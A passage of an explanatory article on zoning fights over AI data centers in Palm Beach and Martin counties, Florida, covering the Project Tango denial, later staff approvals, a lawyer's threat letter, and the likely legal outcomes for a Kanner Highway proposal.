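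The commissioners then refused the request 5-1-1. The hearing lasted more than 12 hours, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango AI data center*. The commissioners concluded that a data center of this kind was incompatible with the county's comprehensive plan. Commissioner Marci Woodward had wanted to hear that the project was still the data center the county had approved earlier, but was "more convinced now than ever that it's not", according to WPTV's *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*. That reason was easier to defend in court than the size of the crowd, because it was based on the county's plan and past decisions.

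The refusal was "without prejudice", which leaves an applicant free to apply again. The refusal also left the older approvals in force, and the landowners used them to seek staff approval for more data center space, without a vote by the commissioners.

| Plan for the site | Data center space, with offices | Total floor area | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBA Holdings' enlargement | 1,032,000 sq ft | 3,594,564 sq ft | Commissioners | Refused July 15 |
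| PBA Holdings' smaller plan | 752,000 sq ft | 2,020,000 sq ft | Staff | Approved October 7, with conditions |
| The smaller plan plus a second owner's conversion of a planned warehouse | 1,929,000 sq ft | 2,020,000 sq ft | Staff | Conversion pending |

If staff approve the conversion, the site could have nearly twice the data center space that the commissioners refused, though the total floor area would stay within the limit the commissioners approved in 2025. Stet News' *County denial could bolster behind-scenes case against AI data center* (2026) reports that the commissioners acknowledged after their vote that they had no say in staff's review. Zoning Director Wendy Hernandez told them that staff would consider their view of the project's compatibility.

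Ethan Loeb, who also represents Silver Fox 606 in Indiantown, then wrote to the county for PBA Holdings on September 28. *Project Tango lawyer threatened county* (Engelhardt, 2026) reported that Loeb threatened to sue, warned of "potentially catastrophic financial liability" and said that Hernandez could be personally liable. Loeb objected to requests for noise, vibration and heat studies, and to an 850-foot setback that Loeb said was not in the zoning code. Nine days later, Hernandez approved the smaller plan with many conditions, some unacceptable to the company. The letter may not have caused the approval, since the plan stayed within the existing limit on floor area.

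The dispute continued into the fall. By November 21, Engelhardt wrote, a repeat of the public hearing was near.

No earlier approval for a data center on the Kanner Highway site has come to light, so a refusal could stop the whole project. Martin County's commissioners also decide major site plans themselves, so a developer who lost a public vote would find it harder to get a large project approved by staff. The county would have less of that advantage if the land already had an approved plan that staff could amend.

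A refusal would harm this developer more than it harmed PBA Holdings because the pause would apply to a new application for a large-scale data center. The developer probably couldn't refile until the pause ended, so it would have more reason to sue or negotiate.

### How the case could end

If the zoning already allows a data center, approval with conditions is probably the most likely result. If the site needs rezoning, refusal is at least as likely, because the commissioners are already looking for ways to stop the project.

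Conditions could address many of the residents' complaints. The commissioners could limit noise at the nearest homes, require the developer to move the generators away from the school, or allow generator tests only when pupils are absent. They would need to base each condition on the code and on evidence of a problem the project would cause. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida case, the US Supreme Court held that when a government demands land or money in return for a permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A condition can also be so expensive that the developer gives up the project.

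An approval would not necessarily be final, because affected neighbors can sue within 30 days if they believe it conflicts with the comprehensive plan. In *Pinecrest Lakes v. Shidel* (2001), a Martin County case, an appeals court upheld an order to demolish apartment buildings that were inconsistent with the county's plan. The developer had put them up during a neighbor's lawsuit. A data center developer that built before such a case ended would risk a similar order.

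The Kanner Highway developer is less likely to withdraw while the pause lasts, because it would lose its place under the old cutoff. Silver Fox 606 could withdraw its Indiantown plan and return with a new one because the village had no pause. The Kanner Highway developer would do better to revise the plan within the existing application or ask for a postponement, as PBA Holdings did twice before the July vote.

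The county and the developer could settle after a refusal or a threatened lawsuit. The developer might accept a smaller building, quieter cooling or a different site in return for approval. The commissioners would have to approve the agreement, and a settlement under the Bert Harris Act must still protect the public interest served by the rules it relaxes. If the terms would conflict with a state statute, a court must approve them too.
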